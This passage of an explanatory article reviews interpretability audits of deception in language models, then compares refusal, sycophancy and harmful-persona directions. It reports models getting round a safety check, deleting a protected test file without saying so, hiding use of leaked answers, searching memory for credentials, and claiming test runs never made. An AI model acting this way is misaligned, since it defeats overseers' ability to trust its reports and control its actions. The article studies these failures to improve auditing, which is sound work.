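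| Planned a way round a safety check that had blocked its script | Evasion; secrecy; policy violation | A comment telling the user to add the blocked setting later |
| Deleted a test file it had orders not to modify, and didn't report this | Self-aware rule breaking | That "removing a file is different" |

The episode with the accidental answer is the closest to a comparison between an honest mistake and a lie. The model was told not to read certain database records, but while fixing another problem it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Features for cheating and having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active as the model disguised what it knew. The features therefore distinguished the accident from the cover-up, but the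 model's written reasoning did too.

The blocked script is a better test of what features add, because the text didn't mention concealment or evasion. But Anthropic doesn't conclude that the model was being deceptive. Other evidence suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. The features are consistent with this, because they could represent getting around a check even if the model didn't consider that wrong. An auditor therefore can't tell from an active secrecy feature whether the model intends to deceive anyone.

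No feature appears in all four rows. "Strategic manipulation" appears in two, and it was also active in a fifth episode, flagged by the large-scale monitoring, when the model was only searching a computer for the criteria used to grade its work. This looks more like partial overlap between episodes than a fixed set of components. However, many dictionary features are active at any given token, and the table contains only those that researchers chose to report. They could have left out a component common to all the episodes because its label sounded harmless.

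### When strengthening a feature prevents misconduct

Anthropic also tested whether features like these cause misconduct. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering the model away from this feature reduced the searching, but so did steering it moderately towards the feature.

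Suppressing the feature led the model to try ordinary methods without considering a search of the memory. When the feature was amplified, the model more often pointed out that the task was unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, but stronger amplification made it less common. The researchers saw this pattern repeatedly in features associated with overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions.

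They suggest that such features represent both an action and its wrongness, so that a small increase makes the action more salient and a large one triggers a refusal. They cite as support that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarities are weaker evidence than the refusals, because no cosine similarity exceeded 0.13, so less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length lay along any one of these directions.

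An auditor who amplified a deception feature and saw less deception might therefore wrongly conclude that the feature was unrelated to it. The published example involves risky code, so it is unknown whether suppressing "strategic manipulation" would have prevented either cover-up.

Researchers suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested using three directions computed from contrasting prompts, rather than dictionary features. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but its deception ratings rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

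### From features to written explanations

In the transcript with the deleted test file, Anthropic's researchers found no dictionary feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. They also used an activation verbalizer, a network trained to describe an activation vector in words. Its descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 per cent of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", although the model never wrote about grading in this transcript.

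This is one of the few cases in which auditors had independent evidence of something the features missed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a verbalizer can produce false details. The task's instructions also mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer's output may reflect those instructions rather than any reasoning about a grader.

Anthropic had already used an earlier form of this tool alongside dictionary features for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability work on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, that the model was aware of breaking rules when it took reckless actions. By September, the main white-box method in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was a natural language autoencoder, which also turns activation vectors into written explanations. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for differences between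 what the model represented and what it wrote.

In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no means of running code. The explanations at the point where it made this claim described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic classed this as awareness of fabrication, which is close to the belief element in Coleman and Kay's account of lying.

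A written explanation has a grammar, as Goddard insists an explication must, so it can state who knows what and who is misleading whom, which a list of active features leaves out. But this makes errors harder to recognise. Anyone reading the conversation could infer that the model hadn't run the game, and the network that writes the explanations might have inferred this too, from information in the activations. The explanation would then be true without showing that the model represented its own claim as false.

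### How often do features miss deception?

These investigations show that features can help explain a reply that already looks suspicious. In Opus 4.5, auditors used features to link an omission to training against prompt injection, which gave the developers something to fix. In Mythos Preview, they used features to flag training transcripts that people might not otherwise have read. In each case, the auditors relied on several features and other evidence, not on a single feature for deception.

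These results don't establish a miss rate. A concealment feature that misses half of all cover-ups would still be active in both of two cover-ups a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the researchers chose the relevant features after seeing what the model had done.

One could estimate the feature's miss rate by having people look for cover-ups in transcripts without using the feature. If they found 30 and the feature was active in 12, it would have missed 60 per cent of them. But people mostly find cases in which the model's words or actions reveal the deception, and words like "sneaky" may themselves activate the feature. The miss rate could be much higher for deception that leaves no trace in the text. The September audit has the same limitation, because Anthropic applied the new method to transcripts that its monitoring of behaviour had already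 flagged.

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know what an audit should find, but the planting can itself create features that make the secret easier to find. Tests with a known outcome may be more useful. Anthropic gives models coding tasks in which the solution is hidden in the files, and checks whether they admit to using it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1 per cent of the time. An auditor could compare how often concealment features are active in those cases with how often they are active when the model admits using the answer. The result would apply only to this kind of omission, because a feature that is reliably active during it might not be active when a model makes a false excuse or bluffs.

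## Refusal, sycophancy and harmful personas compared with deception

The audits found features for concealment, secrecy and manipulation, but no single feature was active in every cover-up. This may be because the meaning of "deceive" has several parts that can occur separately. If so, a single direction should more easily capture concepts with fewer parts, or with parts that nearly always occur together. Refusal, sycophancy and harmful personas, which auditors also care about, can serve as test cases.

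### A predicted order

To refuse a request is to convey that one won't fulfil it. Refusing also seems to require being able to fulfil it, since someone with no car can't refuse to lend you one. A sycophant says pleasing things to win favour, whether or not they are true, so a guest who praises a meal because he enjoyed it isn't being sycophantic.

Harmful personas are harder to define. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes an "evil" persona as one that seeks to harm and manipulate people out of malice and hatred. A persona is a lasting disposition, so its parts can appear in different replies.

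| Concept | What seems necessary | What can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | A request, the ability to meet it, and a reply that conveys unwillingness | The reason |
| Deception | An intention to create a false belief, and success | The means, such as a lie, a misleading truth or an omission |
| Sycophancy | A pleasing remark, indifference to its truth, and a wish for favour | Whether the remark is praise or agreement |
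| Harmful persona | A lasting wish to harm people | The motive, the method and the victim |

On these analyses, refusal should be the easiest to capture in one direction, followed by deception, sycophancy and harmful personas. The parts of refusal usually occur together, and most of them are visible in the conversation. Deception has few parts, but they depend on what people believe. Sycophancy involves a motive and possibly insincerity, and it has two quite different forms. A harmful persona is the closest to a family-resemblance concept, because two evil characters may share little beyond the harm they want to do.

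### Refusal has a common core and several directions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) attributed refusal in chat models largely to one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in which each direction, and any positively weighted sum of them, controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues also separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from one for refusing it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

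Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of request that a model might turn down. Some were harmful, while others were incomplete or assumed the model had a body. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for requests the model should turn down. In Gemma 2 9B, directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities of about 0.96 or more, while directions for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

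A cosine similarity of 0.5 suggests that two kinds of refusal share something, but it could also arise because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for harmless requests are perpendicular vectors *a*, *b* and *c*, each of length 1. The refusal directions are then *a* − *c* and *b* − *c*. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2, even though *a* and *b* have nothing in common.

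The dictionary features are better evidence of a common core. Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. A small group ranked highly across the 11 kinds, while a longer list belonged to only one or a few kinds, such as replies with legal disclaimers. But the automatic labels for some shared features depended on the examples, so the same feature could get a label about harm in one dataset and one about the model's abilities in another.

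Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations made the models refuse more. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether a model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. In Gemma, for example, the direction from requests that assume the model has a body made it cite its own limitations every time, whereas most of the safety directions made it give moral or legal reasons. However, at the strengths they report in most detail, the models also refused nearly all harmless requests, so differences in the directions' effectiveness would be hard to detect.

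The directions for harmful requests were more similar to one another than to those for impossible or unclear requests. Componential analysis predicts this division, because "I can't" and "I don't understand" aren't refusals in the strict sense. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar separation in the same model, with an angle of 75° (a cosine of 0.26) between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for declining questions about the model itself.

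### Sycophancy as agreement without correctness

An earlier experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, used the same kind of dictionary to compare refusal and sycophancy. The researchers tried to rebuild a steering direction for each concept from a few dictionary features. Two features were enough for refusal, and one of them was most active on apologies. Two other selection methods gave the same pair.

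The researchers rebuilt the sycophancy direction from three features, which were active on answers, repeated phrases and multiple-choice formats. The rebuilt direction steered the model less effectively than the original. In two Gemma models, they found no small combination of features that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

One feature from the Phi-3 sycophancy direction seemed to track truth. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 56.1 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the model itself. That is impressive if the task was to pick one of four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent, but much less so if it was to classify answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers describe the task both ways. The result didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

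Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated the forms of sycophancy before looking for directions. In one example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that repeats this answer is agreeing sycophantically if it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. If the user had said 6, repeating the answer would be genuine agreement. The researchers varied praise for the user separately.

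Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise have distinct representations. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with similarities below 0.2. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

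For the two kinds of agreement, two shared components could explain the same results. Suppose the model has a direction *a* for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction *k* for giving the correct answer:

| | The user is right | The user is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model agrees | *a* + *k* | *a* |
| The model disagrees | 0 | *k* |

If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives ⅔(*a* − *k*) for sycophantic agreement and ⅔(*a* + *k*) for genuine agreement. The cosine similarity between these is

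(|*a*|² − |*k*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*k*|²)

This value is 1 when the model represents only agreement, and 0 when it represents agreement and correctness equally strongly. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 would mean that the early layers represent little more than agreement, and that by layer 25 correctness is represented almost as strongly as agreement.

The same model explains why steering is selective. Adding *a* − *k* pushes the language model towards both agreement and incorrect answers. When the user is wrong, these effects reinforce each other because agreeing is incorrect. When the user is right, they oppose each other because agreeing is correct. Sycophantic agreement can thus have its own steering direction without being a separate concept in the language model. Componential analysis succeeds here, and the component that matters is close to the belief element of a lie, since the language model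 agrees with something it would otherwise deny.

Praise doesn't fit into this scheme, so sycophancy as a whole is at least two things. It is less clear whether abandoning a correct answer under repeated pressure is a third. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of conversations with several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen give way 0.26 turns earlier on average, while steering with the direction for genuine agreement had almost no effect (0.02 turns). But they computed new directions from replies in that benchmark, so the test doesn't show that giving way under pressure shares a direction with repeating a single error.

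Steering a model along directions that overlap little with the sycophancy direction can also change how sycophantic it is. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for roles such as a sceptic. These changed sycophancy about as much as the sycophancy direction did, although their cosine similarity to it was below 0.17. A model may become less sycophantic simply because it has become more critical of everything.

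### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o using a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the harmful training, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

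The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the study's misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before the standard test detected any misalignment. An auditor would want a deception feature to work much like this, although here the auditor already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

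Several of the other nine features were about sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They used labels to choose 126 features from those whose activity had changed most, and 25 of these produced misalignment when amplified. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62 per cent of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful training. Labels were some help here, unlike in the hidden-role game. In three of the models, the chosen features produced average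 misalignment rates of 2 to 5 per cent at their best strengths, while random features from the same pool produced 0.2 per cent or less.

The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different harmful persona. One persona wanted the whole world to worship it, another laid down rules about gender, and the third called for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues also found that features that were effective at producing misalignment weren't always effective at reducing it when suppressed. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing each model's strongest feature did not consistently restore good behaviour across the different kinds of harmful training.

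If a concept has many alternative forms, a researcher needs only one of them to produce an example of it, but has to cover all of them to detect or prevent it. So a feature that reliably makes a model evil may not reliably detect evil. If a concept instead requires several parts to be present together, producing an example may take several features, but blocking any one part should prevent it.

### Persona vectors

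Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. To compute one, they prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, keep the replies that succeed, and take the difference between the two sets' average activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists seven that they found in two open models, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses such directions to detect deception and sycophancy.

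A persona that has a vector may not have a dictionary feature. The evil vector could be a sum of narrower features, like the separate ones for violence, manipulation tactics and jailbreaking attempts that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) lists in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Such a sum would resemble a list of components, although violence and manipulation may be alternative ways of being evil rather than conditions that must both hold.

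*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) examined what the evil vector covers by sorting the replies used to compute it into psychologist Roy Baumeister's four types of harm: as a means to an end, from wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure. Harm from wounded pride or for an ideal was rare throughout. The vector might therefore miss a plausible kind of harmful AI, an idealist that thinks the harm is justified.

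Its effect was also modest in their base models, which had not been trained as assistants. In one comparison, steering with a vector computed from character descriptions raised the average evil rating from about 2 to 14 out of 100.

### Does the order hold?

Refusal was the easiest of these concepts to decompose, as predicted. It has the clearest common core, and two dictionary features could approximate its direction in Phi-3. Deception was much harder to decompose than its predicted second place. Features labelled as deception often stayed inactive during lies, and probes trained on one kind of lie often failed on others. Sycophancy splits into agreement and praise, as its definition suggests. Single features produced harmful personas, which were predicted to be the hardest, more strongly than any labelled feature produced or prevented deception.

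Most of these comparisons involve different models and measures, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, applied the same methods to six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often the model showed the intended behaviour across 50 prompts. For the last column, they computed the difference of averages using only the dictionary features that best separated the examples.

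| Concept | Linear probe | Difference of averages | Best result with selected features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 24 | 38 | 46 |
| Refusal | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Survival instinct | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Refusal does better than sycophancy in every column, as predicted. But coordination with other AIs, which seems to have more parts than refusal, does better than refusal in two columns, and preferring an immediate reward comes last despite its simple definition. A behaviour that is already common has less room to rise, so the figures depend on baseline rates as well as on how well a direction captures a concept. The selected features numbered between 1,000 and 10,000, far more than the components on any linguist's list.

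### Training a behaviour as a unit

Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and penalise it for complying, whatever the reason for the refusal. This training could lead the model to represent refusal as a single direction, even if the concept is complicated. Developers can't train against deception as consistently, because a grader can penalise only the deceptions it detects.

There is some evidence that training can simplify representations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how many directions are needed to describe the differences between personas, using

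(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*. With equal variance along four directions, the result is 4. If one direction has a variance of 97 and the other three have 1 each, it falls to about 1.06. The measure fell in a Qwen3 model after training on insecure code, so the personas varied along fewer directions. But this compares all personas with one another and doesn't show that "evil" itself became a single direction.

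Training a behaviour as a unit may strengthen its direction, but it isn't necessary for creating one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors after only 0.22 per cent of the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model, long before anyone rewarded or penalised its behaviour. These early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Joad and colleagues also cite Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that models already refuse many requests before assistant training, and that refusal directions from trained assistants work in models without that training.

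Visible wording seems to explain the order better than the number of components or training does. Refusals use stock phrases, praise has its own vocabulary, and cartoonish villains are obvious from what they say. Sycophantic agreement and deception can use the same words as honest replies, so a model has to compare the words with the information it has. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for praise worked by layer 8, while the direction for sycophantic agreement didn't clearly separate it from genuine agreement until about layer 20.

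Researchers could test these explanations by rewarding a small model for an invented behaviour with unrelated parts, such as rounding numbers down and recommending trains over planes, while varying the wording of its replies. If one direction then controlled both habits, training them together would be enough to create it. If each habit kept its own direction, something else would have to explain why refusal is simple.
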